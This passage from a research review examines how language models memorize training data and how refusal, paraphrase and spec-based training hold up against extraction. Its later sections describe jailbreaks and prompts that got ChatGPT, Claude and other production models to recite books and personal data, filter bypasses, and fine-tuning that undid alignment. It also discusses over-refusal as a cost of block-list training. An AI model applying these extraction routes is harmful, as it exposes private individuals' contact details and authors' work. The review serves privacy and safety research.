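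The correction is therefore weakest for heavily repeated personal data, which is also the data models are most likely to memorize. Numbers may also be difficult. In ordinary web text, 10 percent of tokens exceeded a threshold that only 4 percent exceeded in answers full of numbers.

Suppressing exact wording can also leave the facts in the output. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, a weak correction cut exact recitation from 54 to 25 percent, while the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 31 to 36 percent. Although a paraphrased speech is no longer a copy, private details such as a person's address may remain after paraphrasing.

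### Whether the signal is the cause

Reciting a string exactly requires near-certainty at every token, so almost any disturbance of a model's activations will make the string less likely. So a correction that makes a phone number less likely may not have acted on the place where the model recalls the number. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested how often general disturbance explains a correction's apparent success.

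Lee and colleagues examined a popular method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many "features", ideally with one recognizable meaning each. Researchers look for features that seem to represent personal data and suppress them. The team fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes, each ending with a name, patient ID, phone number and email address. For each type of detail, at three layers in each model, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the detail's probability, which gave 36 cases.

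Seventeen of the 36 cases were successes by the usual standard, a clear drop in the probability of the private string. Lee and colleagues then added two requirements. The private tokens had to fall in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, since a less probable token can still be the model's top choice. Pushing on the chosen feature also had to have at least five times the effect of a random push of the same size. Only one case passed, the feature for names in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

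In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random pushes reduced the probability of names more than the chosen feature did for all 50 validation pairs. In three of the nine layers tested, the selection procedure chose the same feature for all four types of detail. Accuracy on general and medical benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point in the one case that passed, but fell by 12 to 34 points in two failed cases that the researchers checked.

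Some of the failures may have occurred because the models had not memorized the data, so there was no memorization to explain. A follow-up test found clear memorization of email addresses in all three models but largely none of phone numbers or patient IDs. Email addresses are therefore the better test, but in the follow-up, every candidate feature for them had about the same effect as a random push.

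This objection is weaker against the other interventions. In four tests on small models, Zhang and colleagues recalibrated their system on randomly chosen tokens. The models still recited between 18 and 31 percent of the sequences tested, compared with none when the calibration used tokens with high ω. But in two of the tests, even the random version cut recitation from about 100 percent to 21 and 31 percent, so part of the effect is not specific to recall. Slonski used the trained probes to disturb Pythia 1B. This made its predictions on memorized texts about as poor as those on unmemorized texts but barely changed the latter, whereas a crude disturbance would have worsened both.

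Rupa and Andy's result suggests the opposite. They edited the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, at the layer where the signal was strongest, to remove the direction their probe reads. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64 to 16 percentage points, but the model kept reciting memorized text, and its average probability per memorized token fell by at most 11 percent. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal.

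These findings can be reconciled because Slonski intervened in many layers and used a search to tune the strength of each intervention, while Rupa and Andy changed only one layer. Still, a probe can evidently detect a sign of recitation that the model barely uses to recite. Training a model to suppress that sign could make the probe's reading look better without making phone numbers any harder to extract.

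### Reading, using and reporting

A probe shows that someone who can read a model's activations can detect a signal in them. The model may still not use that signal to change what it writes, which it would have to do to hold back. Even if it does, it may not be able to tell a user "this comes from my training data", because that also requires connecting the signal to words.

A brief search found no study that asks models whether they are reciting. The closest is by Duarte and colleagues, who wanted to find out which books commercial models were trained on. They showed a model a real passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asked which was the original. They repeated the question in all 24 possible orders because models tend to favour certain answer positions. ChatGPT identified the real text for nearly 80 percent of the passages from *The Hobbit*, and did significantly worse on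 a book published after its training. People found the task hard for both old and new books.

This tests whether a model can recognize a text it is shown, which is easier than noticing that its own output is memorized. A correct choice also doesn't show that the model has any access to its own memory. Wei and colleagues found that, in the Hubble models, four copies of a passage in the training data were enough for a model to begin assigning it a higher probability than a paraphrase. A model could choose the original because of that higher probability, without being able to explain the choice.

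Research on what models know about themselves mostly concerns abilities other than recognizing extraction. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 200 multiple-choice questions on whether models can track their own cognitive processes, with a focus on reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that apparent gains in self-knowledge can come from prompt wording or shortcuts that work only on one benchmark.

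A model can report that it has memorized the Gettysburg Address just because the speech is famous, without using any information about its own state. A stranger's phone number isn't famous, so personal data would be a stricter test. Researchers could have a model write out phone numbers from its training data and equally plausible invented ones, and ask after each whether it was recalling or guessing. If it answered "recalling" equally often for both, its reports would be useless as a safeguard.

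A model could fail that test and still learn to recite less. *ParaPO* (2025), for example, trains models to prefer paraphrases to memorized passages, and so looks for the same signal in behaviour.

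## How models are trained not to recite, and at what cost

Developers can train a model to withhold training data based on either the question it receives or the text it is about to write. Training on the question is simple if the developer knows whom to protect, because the developer can show the model many questions about each person and train it to refuse them. Training on the text needs no list of people, but the model has to learn to avoid passages it has memorized, including ones the developer never identified.

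### Refusal by name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to be forgotten. A developer can't easily honour a request by deleting the relevant pages and retraining the model, because retraining a large model is too expensive. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried the cheaper approach of teaching an already trained model to refuse questions about particular people.

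The researchers needed real people a model could already answer questions about. They collected names from a public set of trivia questions, kept those with a Wikipedia summary of 100 to 500 words, and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers from each summary. After checks, the dataset covered 2,492 people. They then tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the questions. It answered at least 80 percent correctly for 466 people, whom the researchers treated as deeply memorized. These people's Wikipedia pages had, on average, nearly twice as many monthly views as the others'.

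"Deeply memorized" is a looser standard here than reciting 50 tokens exactly. A second model judged the answers and accepted any that did not contradict the reference, so vague answers could pass. Some answers, such as a person's nationality, are also easy to guess from a name.

The researchers put a tenth of the 466 people (about 47) in a "forget set", whose details the model should withhold, and the rest in a "retain set", about whom it should answer as before. The training has three steps:

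1. Take half of the questions about each person in the forget set and replace the true answers with refusals that include the person's name. A typical one begins "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about". GPT-4 wrote 100 variants.
2. Make more examples by swapping names, which the researchers call contrastive data augmentation. A question about the nationality of the poet Robert Burns becomes a question about the nationality of a comedian in the forget set, with a refusal as the answer. For people in the retain set, the new question gets whatever answer the original model gives.
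3. Fine-tune the model on the refusals while protecting its answers about everyone else. One way is to train it on the retain set's answers at the same time. Another is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's.

Liu and colleagues tested the result on the other half of the questions, which the model had not seen in training. They calculated two scores, given here as percentages:

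forget score = 1 − (accuracy on the forget set after training / accuracy before)

retain score = accuracy on the retain set after training / accuracy before

A perfect method would score 100 on both. The table compares an older approach, in which the model learns to answer "I don't know", with refusals that name the person.

| Answer the model learns | Protection for other people | Forget score | Retain score |
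|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with name | None | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| Refusal with name | KL penalty | 93.69 | 67.82 |
| Refusal with name | Training on retain set | 81.06 | 76.25 |
| "I don't know" | KL penalty | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| "I don't know" | Training on retain set | 89.65 | 60.58 |

When training did nothing to preserve answers about other people, the model stopped answering questions about almost anyone. With the KL penalty, it withheld nearly everything about the people on the list, but it also lost about a third of its correct answers about people not on it. Naming the person in the refusal helped the model learn whom the refusal applied to. Adding examples made by swapping names also helped, though less consistently. It raised the forget score by 10 points when the researchers trained on the retain set, and the retain score by 4 points when they used the KL penalty.

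The damage was mostly limited to questions about people. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell from 62.5 to 60.8 percent with the KL penalty. But a short list did more harm than a long one. When the forget set contained only 1 percent of the people, the retain score dropped to 28. The researchers had tied the number of retain examples in each round of training to the size of the forget set, so a short list left the model with few reminders of whom it should still answer questions about. A developer could probably avoid this by using more of them, at the cost of longer training. (Each run in the study took only one or two hours on two graphics processors.)

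The method also can't separate sensitive facts from harmless ones. It trains the model to withhold everything about a person on the list, even their nationality, which Liu and colleagues name as a limitation. The questions came from the subjects' Wikipedia pages, so revealing most of the withheld facts would not have counted as a leak. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a list of names and apply it to new questions, but it did not test phone numbers or home addresses.

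### What a refusal gives away

If a chatbot says it can't discuss a particular person, the user learns that the person is on its block list. Somebody who wants an old scandal forgotten may not want that, since a curious user will then look elsewhere for information.

The model's mistaken refusals make it slightly harder to tell who is on the list. Suppose a user asks one question about each of the 466 people, and all the answers lost with the KL penalty have turned into refusals. The model would refuse about 44 of the 47 questions about people on the list and about 135 of the 419 questions about everyone else, so only one refusal in four would concern a listed person. But if the user asks ten questions about each person, and the mistakes are spread evenly, a listed person will get about nine refusals and anyone else about three. Over-refusal therefore hides the list only from a user who asks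 few questions about each person, and developers will want to reduce it anyway.

Training the model to answer "I don't know" hides the list better, but it lowered the retain score by about 16 points in both settings. The answer is also false, and it is not very convincing when the person is famous and the model can describe their colleagues in detail.

Developers can better answer the objection by protecting a kind of information instead of a list of people. If a model refuses to give out any private individual's home address, the refusal doesn't reveal who has asked for protection or whether the model has memorized the address. The developer also doesn't have to collect the names of people who want privacy and train them into the weights. This seems to answer the objection for contact details, but it doesn't help someone who wants the model to withhold a kind of biographical fact that it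 gives about other people.

### Preferring the paraphrase

Paraphrase Preference Optimization, the method in *ParaPO*, trains a model to avoid the wording of memorized text, whatever the user asked for.

To find passages that the model had memorized, the researchers first took a million web documents from the Pile, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each, and compared the next 32 tokens of its output with the real text. They scored the overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They used the 16,000 highest-scoring passages as the training set. Text can score high because the model memorized it or because it is easy to predict, so the set probably includes some of both.

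A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then paraphrased each passage. For example, it changed "It is a place where your expertise will be valued", from a job advertisement for a medical centre in Nashville, to "This is an environment where your skills will be recognized".

The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that developers normally use to teach a model which of two answers people like better. For a memorized passage x and its paraphrase y, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

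loss(x, y) = −log σ( β [ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a passage, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how far the model has to move before the loss becomes small.

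Invented numbers for the job advertisement show how the loss changes. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the paraphrase by 2 and lowers that of the original by 18, the difference in the brackets is 20, which multiplying by β reduces to 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the loss is now 0.13, and this pair's effect on the weights is about a quarter of what it was at first.

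A fall of 18 is enough to make recitation rare when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. If the fall is spread evenly over the passage's 96 tokens, each token's probability is multiplied by about 0.83. A token that had a 99 percent chance now has 82 percent, and the chance of reciting 32 such tokens in a row drops from 72 percent to about 0.2 percent. But a token with an 82 percent chance is still the most likely one, so the model would still recite the whole passage with greedy decoding. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the passage is hard to extract.

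### Results on Llama 3.1

*ParaPO* reports four main measures of copying. For web pages and books, the model received the beginning of each passage, and the score is the percentage of outputs whose ROUGE-L against the real continuation exceeded 0.5. For creative writing, the model wrote stories, poems and speeches, and the score is the percentage of 11-grams (runs of eleven consecutive words or word pieces) that also occur in the Pile. For quotations, where a high score is good, the model had to produce a public-domain poem or the opening of a public-domain book from its title.

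The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. The second and third rows are controls.

| Training | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Preference training on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Preference training on memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

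The training passages all came from web pages, and none came from the test sets. The fall from 15.6 to 1.6 on books is the most impressive result because the model had to apply what it learned to a different kind of text. Gradient-based unlearning, a baseline, removed the targeted books almost completely but lowered the score on web pages only to about 28.

The control with random passages produced only about a fifth of the reduction on books, so most of the reduction there depended on training on memorized passages. On web pages, the control produced about three quarters of the reduction. Much of the improvement on web pages may therefore come from a general preference for the style of machine-written paraphrases, which has little to do with memory.

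The researchers also compared the model's probabilities for 10,000 other documents before and after training. The probability fell most for text that had been very likely before training. They take this as a sign that the model can distinguish memorized text from other text, but the same pattern would also appear if the model had become less confident about anything highly predictable.

Llama 3.1 became somewhat worse at other tasks, falling from 64.0 to 61.2 on a broad test of knowledge and from 58.0 to 53.5 on maths problems. The side effects were smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, whose maths score rose slightly, but the benefit on web pages was smaller too (35.3 to 29.5). The researchers did not test models above 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

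### Why this may not protect a phone number

Both versions of the Nashville advertisement mention Nashville. A faithful paraphrase keeps the facts. If a memorized passage contained a phone number, its paraphrase would normally contain the number too. Training on the pair would then teach the model to change the words around the number but do little to teach it to withhold the number.

The tests in *ParaPO* support this concern, although they involve fiction rather than personal data. They measured how often stories written by Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, shared many events or characters with existing books. After paraphrase training, the share of stories with substantial overlap in events fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percent, but the share with substantial overlap in characters rose from 5.9 to 6.4 percent. *ParaPO* itself concludes that its method does not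 fully address privacy risks.

Paraphrase training may also do less to prevent models from reciting short passages. In Tulu's stories, it halved the share of 11-grams that occur in the Pile, from 7.5 to 3.8 percent, but barely changed the share of 5-grams, from 97.4 to 97.0 percent. Most 5-grams are ordinary phrases, so a large fall was unlikely. Still, the researchers suspect that the model learns to leave a memorized passage only after writing a long stretch of it, by which point it could have finished a phone number.

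Developers could adapt the method by pairing each memorized passage with a version that leaves out the contact details or replaces them with a placeholder. The model would then learn to prefer text without those details, which is closer to what privacy requires. It might also learn to leave out contact details that a user has supplied and wants to keep, so the training set would also need examples that keep them.

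### What ordinary instruction tuning does

Researchers can also use Tulu to measure how much recitation falls when developers aren't trying to reduce it. Its developers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example conversations, then used preference training and reinforcement learning to improve its answers. *ParaPO* gives scores for each stage, though its baseline for books differs slightly from the one above.

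| Model | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After example conversations | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| After all stages (Tulu 3 8B) | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B with paraphrase training | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Ordinary instruction tuning reduced copying at least as much as paraphrase training did in the base model, and it made the model slightly better at quoting. The public mostly uses instruction-tuned models, so the last two rows are the fairer test of paraphrase training. In those rows, paraphrase training further reduced copying on web pages and in creative writing, but the model already copied almost nothing from books, and it lost most of its ability to quote.

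Perhaps an instruction-tuned model recites less because it has learned to respond to a pasted passage instead of continuing it. The memorized text is evidently still there, because the model can quote a poem when asked for it by title. ChatGPT also recited very little until Nasr and colleagues found a way to make it recite more. Instruction tuning seems to change a model's propensity to recite (what it outputs when nobody is trying to extract anything) much more than its capability. A low score on these tests could therefore give a developer false confidence.

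### Quotations that users want

Paraphrase training nearly eliminated Llama's ability to quote, which fell from 26.5 to 1.5. Students want the real text of a poem, and programmers want the exact wording of a software licence, so a model that can only paraphrase is less useful to them. It may also mislead people if it presents its own wording as the original.

The researchers' solution was to let the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, switch copying on or off. They attached one of two system prompts to each training pair. With "Copying: No", the model learned to prefer the paraphrase as before, and with "Copying: Yes", they reversed the pair so that it learned to prefer the original. They mixed these pairs with an equal amount of general preference data to preserve the model's other skills.

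| Tulu 3 8B | Web pages | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Original model, with a prompt asking for original text | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Trained with switch, copying off | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Trained with switch, copying on | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

The model quotes almost as well as before when copying is on, and with copying off it recites far less than a model that is only told to be original. Without the general preference data, turning copying off reduced the web score to 0.1, but the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it answers ordinary requests, fell from 32.8 to 5.2. With that data mixed in, the AlpacaEval score still fell considerably, to 23.9.

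The switch suits products with a single purpose. A company that offers a story-writing tool can leave copying off, and a library can leave it on. The switch is less useful for a general chatbot, whose users may ask for a poem and a new story in the same conversation. The developer would need a way to recognize each kind of request and set the switch to match. Because the switch can turn copying back on, the training must suppress memorized text without removing it. A company that hosts a model can control the system prompt, but anyone who downloads the weights can write a new one that allows copying.

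The objection about quotations is much weaker for personal data. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a model to recite a private individual's phone number from memory. People want exact contact details for businesses and public services, but a search tool can supply those and is more likely to have the current number. As the WhatsApp case showed, an assistant asked for a helpline number can give out a stranger's instead. A model that declined to produce phone numbers from memory would be only slightly less useful, provided it could still copy them from search results or the user's own documents.

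### What developers say they train for

OpenAI trains its models using its Model Spec, a published document that describes how they should behave. The Spec has covered both copying and privacy since its first version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, lists "Respect creators and their rights" and "Protect people's privacy" among the rules. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that both rules remained in the next major version, which also classed sensitive personal data as "restricted" content. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a revision, rules out detailed help with invading somebody's privacy just as it rules out bomb-making instructions.

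The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) explains how a model should treat restricted content that a user supplies. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, because the user already has the information. But it should use only what is in the user's input, and should not fill in missing parts of disallowed content or use a title or link to retrieve such content.

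This rule works well for the half-finished newsletter. If a user pastes the first half and the model's continuation would include the secretary's private phone number, the model should leave the number out, whether the user is an editor or an attacker. The model can follow the rule without detecting that it is reciting. It only has to check whether the number was in the prompt, which is easy, and whether the number is private, which is harder because a private number looks just like a business number.

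OpenAI has since revised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the current version, published on October 29, 2026, is organized around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the version it replaced. The company's "red line" principles, including a commitment to safeguard individuals' privacy, are unchanged. The explanation of root-level rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, now emphasizes "exposing private personal information" more and physical harm less. Mowshowitz considers this shift a mistake, but finds most of the key elements in both versions. New guidance on using a user's history also tells the model not to give away private information.

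These rules depend on the kind of information and the setting, not on whether the model recalled a fact or found it online, so they are closer to protecting a kind of information than to refusal by name. OpenAI also targeted extraction itself in GPT-4's refusal training.

Anthropic relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Much then depends on how the model weighs privacy against helpfulness in a particular case, so its behaviour is harder to predict from the constitution.

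Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. The current Model Spec still says that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as the German news site KIberblick notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured compliance with an earlier version on 596 short test conversations, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Because these figures are averages over the whole document, and the conversations were everyday ones with no attempt to trick the model, they are weak evidence about privacy and even weaker evidence about extraction. Other developers have the same problem. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published standards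 and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

A reporter's informal test gives some idea of how the policies work in practice. Matt Novak of Gizmodo asked several chatbots for his own phone number. According to the article's headline, ChatGPT gave out his number and address. Gemini and Perplexity refused, as did Claude, which cited privacy. Gemini instead offered his work and personal email addresses, both public. Perplexity gave his user name on the messaging app Signal, and strangers could use that to contact him too.

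Novak then told Claude that the reporter had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. Claude still refused, but a single made-up excuse is a mild test compared with what a determined attacker would try.

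## How restraint holds up under pressure

Besides giving a false reason for a request, attackers can send thousands of prompts, and some can train the model further. Researchers have tried both large-scale prompting and further training on models that rarely recite their training data in ordinary use.

### Pushing ChatGPT out of its chat behaviour

Nasr and colleagues first tested ChatGPT with the method that had worked on open models. They generated 50 million tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind it. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related non-conversational model, was about 0.85 percent, 43 times as high.

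The researchers say that ChatGPT appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model. That figure is roughly right for the comparison with its sister model, but OPT, a small open model, had a rate of 0.031 percent, only about one and a half times ChatGPT's.

The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its chat behaviour and produce text resembling the web pages it had trained on. With these prompts, it emitted training data 150 times more often. For $200 in queries, they recovered over 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimate that an attacker with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte.

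To measure how much of the memorized text was personal data, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for names, birthdays, contact details and similar items, and looked up each one in the web text. They found memorized personal data in 16.9 percent of the outputs, including somebody's email signature with contact details. All of it had been on the public web, and some was probably business information, so under contextual integrity not every case would count as a leak. Because the prompts named nobody, an attacker could harvest contact details this way but could not look up a particular person.

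The researchers also tested ChatGPT under ordinary use. They took the 1,000 longest passages it had recited under attack and gave it the beginning of each. It completed the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5 percent of cases, while the sister model did so in 75 percent. Both models had evidently memorized the text, but ChatGPT's later training mostly kept it from reciting the text when a user pasted in the beginning.

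It is unclear how much of this effect OpenAI intended, since ordinary instruction tuning also reduces recitation, and OpenAI described refusal training for GPT-4, not for this model. The result is therefore better evidence about chat training in general than about training aimed at extraction.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it that November. Around then, OpenAI began to block prompts of the kind they had used. Breitenbach and Wood, who worked on security at Dropbox, found in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) that a variation on the attack got past the filter and drew memorized text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported this on January 24, 2024, and OpenAI had widened the filter by January 29.

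Both fixes screened prompts at the system level, and neither removed anything from the model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the researchers' blog post about their study, distinguishes an exploit from a vulnerability. The exploit was one kind of prompt, which is easy to block. The vulnerability is that the model has memorized training data and can stop behaving like a chatbot, which other attacks may take advantage of.

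*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment. According to Cooper, a co-author, the second attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to recover pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT. A filter that looks for one kind of prompt does not prevent this attack.

The 2023 attack did not work on any of the other production models (models that companies offer to the public) that the researchers tried.

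### Books from four production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four production models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and tried to get it to recite the rest. If the model refused, they tried to get around the refusal with an automated jailbreak, making up to 10,000 attempts per book.

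They measured success as near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words of the book in long matching passages / all words in the book

A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words in the book's order, with small gaps allowed. This strict test misses some text that a model did recite. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs do not include the jailbreak.

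| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of reciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

These tests are close to worst cases, because the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 percent of a book. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which they recovered at least 94 percent of each of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a control, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

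Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the single run that extracted the most, so the table does not rank the models. They warn against concluding that one model memorizes more than another or resists extraction better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 recited most of the book for less than $10 without any jailbreak. Gemini's output filter sometimes interrupted the text, but the researchers found ways around it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but once the jailbreak had worked, it answered 480 requests for more text, which together produced nearly the whole book.

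### What the 4 percent is worth

GPT-4.1 is the best evidence for restraint. It needed about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude for this book, and often 10 to 1,000 times as many for others. It also refused again after it had started to recite, stopping at the end of the first chapter of every book that yielded any text in the main experiments. A model that can refuse partway through a recitation is much harder to exploit than one that refuses only at the start.

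Some of GPT-4.1's low scores may reflect weaker memorization rather than restraint. When the researchers tried *A Game of Thrones*, the model kept writing for a while but produced its own version of the scene, with no long passages from the book.

For other books, a follow-up experiment showed that GPT-4.1 had memorized more than the first attempt extracted. The researchers extracted more text by starting again at the beginning of each chapter and retrying after refusals. They also noticed that the model might refuse a request and later fulfil an identical one. Its restraint therefore made extraction slower and more laborious but did not set a firm limit. Even the original 4 percent came to about 3,200 words.

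Making extraction more laborious can be enough to protect a book, because anyone who wants a free copy has easier ways to get one. It also deters casual attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of getting past a refusal, which is roughly what GPT-4.1's result for *Harry Potter* suggests. Someone who tries 100 times has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding, and someone who tries 10,000 times has about an 86 percent chance. However, the company has a good chance of noticing 10,000 suspicious requests.

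A phone number is in one way harder to protect than a book, because it is so short that a single lapse reveals all of it. But the attacker's task is also harder. The automated jailbreak worked partly because the researchers had the real book and could check whether the model had begun to recite it. Someone who wants a stranger's phone number has nothing to compare the answer with. If the model sometimes makes up numbers, the attacker can't easily tell when the jailbreak has worked without calling the number.

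The researchers told all four companies about their method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, as a company might do to build a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and measured how much of the books' actual text the models reproduced. The test covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

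Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries but wrote its own prose, and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced single passages of over 460 words and, by the researchers' main measure, as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced books by more than 30 unrelated writers.

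The 85 to 90 percent figure is much weaker evidence of memorization than it appears. The researchers counted a word of the book as reproduced if it fell in a run of at least five matching words in any of the 100 outputs they generated for each excerpt. Cooper points out that this compares the book with roughly 100 times its length in generated text, and that many five-word phrases will match without memorization. The summaries can also reveal the text, because they keep the order of the original sentences and often contain phrases from them. The researchers removed overlaps of five or more words between the summaries and the matches, but shorter hints remain.

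Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length supports much of this criticism. In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6 percent of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in runs of more than 50. Since the average score was 48.5 percent, runs of more than 50 words covered only about 3 percent of the average book.

For some books, though, the long passages cover much of the text. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* and 44 percent of *The Hunger Games* in runs of more than 50 words. Cooper agrees that these long passages are genuine extraction. The summaries can't explain all the matches either, because about 40 percent of GPT-4o's matching passages of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized.

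The paper also reports two comparisons with unrelated books, which put the rate of chance matches well below the main results. These comparisons don't show how much the summaries revealed. A better control would be a book published after the models were trained, as in Ahmed and colleagues' study.

### Why synthetic text did not work

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with two other kinds of text and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories produced almost no long passages, and Liu and colleagues describe the extraction as near zero in the version they presented at ICML 2026.

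The task was the same each time, so if fine-tuning worked just by disrupting a model's chat behaviour, the synthetic stories should have worked too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already trained on Woolf's novels, and that practising on familiar text restores their access to other text they have memorized. That is plausible, but the evidence is one test book and one set of synthetic stories. Those stories may also have taught the models a plainer style, making them less likely to produce a literary novel's wording.

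The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published both its base and instruction-tuned versions, so they could use the same books at each stage. The base model scored up to 92 percent on their main measure and reproduced a 2,680-word passage. Instruction tuning lowered the scores to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them again to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The short matches inflate these scores, but the fall and recovery are probably real because the researchers used the same measure at every stage.

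This kind of restraint can therefore disappear even if nobody tries to remove it. A company that fine-tunes a model on novels for a writing tool may unknowingly get other writers' text in its output. The study doesn't address whether training on novels would also make a model reproduce phone numbers.

### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

Zhang and Mireshghallah tested personal data directly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They trained on 1,052 factual questions with short answers from Wikipedia, many about obscure subjects. An answer earned 1 point if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it didn't, and nothing if it was empty. None of the questions involved email addresses.

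The researchers asked three models for 200 hard-to-guess Enron email addresses before and after this training. For each address, they worded the question five ways, sampled ten answers to each wording, and used the best result. Verbatim recall is the share of the 200 addresses that a model reproduced exactly. In a second test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could, without naming anybody in the prompt.

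| Model | Verbatim recall | Real addresses listed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, the increase is from 31 of the 200 addresses to 74. The largest model had the largest gain, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the only reason.

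None of the 100 decoys appeared, but they are almost impossible to guess, so the lists are a better check on whether training made DeepSeek guess more freely. If it had, more of the listed addresses should have been invented. But the share of real addresses barely changed, from 82.0 to 82.2 percent.

This result differs from those of the other studies because DeepSeek refused less than 9 percent of the time, both before and after training. Before training, the model usually tried to answer and got the address wrong, so restraint had not protected most of the addresses. Training made it better at finding the right one, and leakage more than doubled. A developer who checked only the refusal rate would have seen no change.

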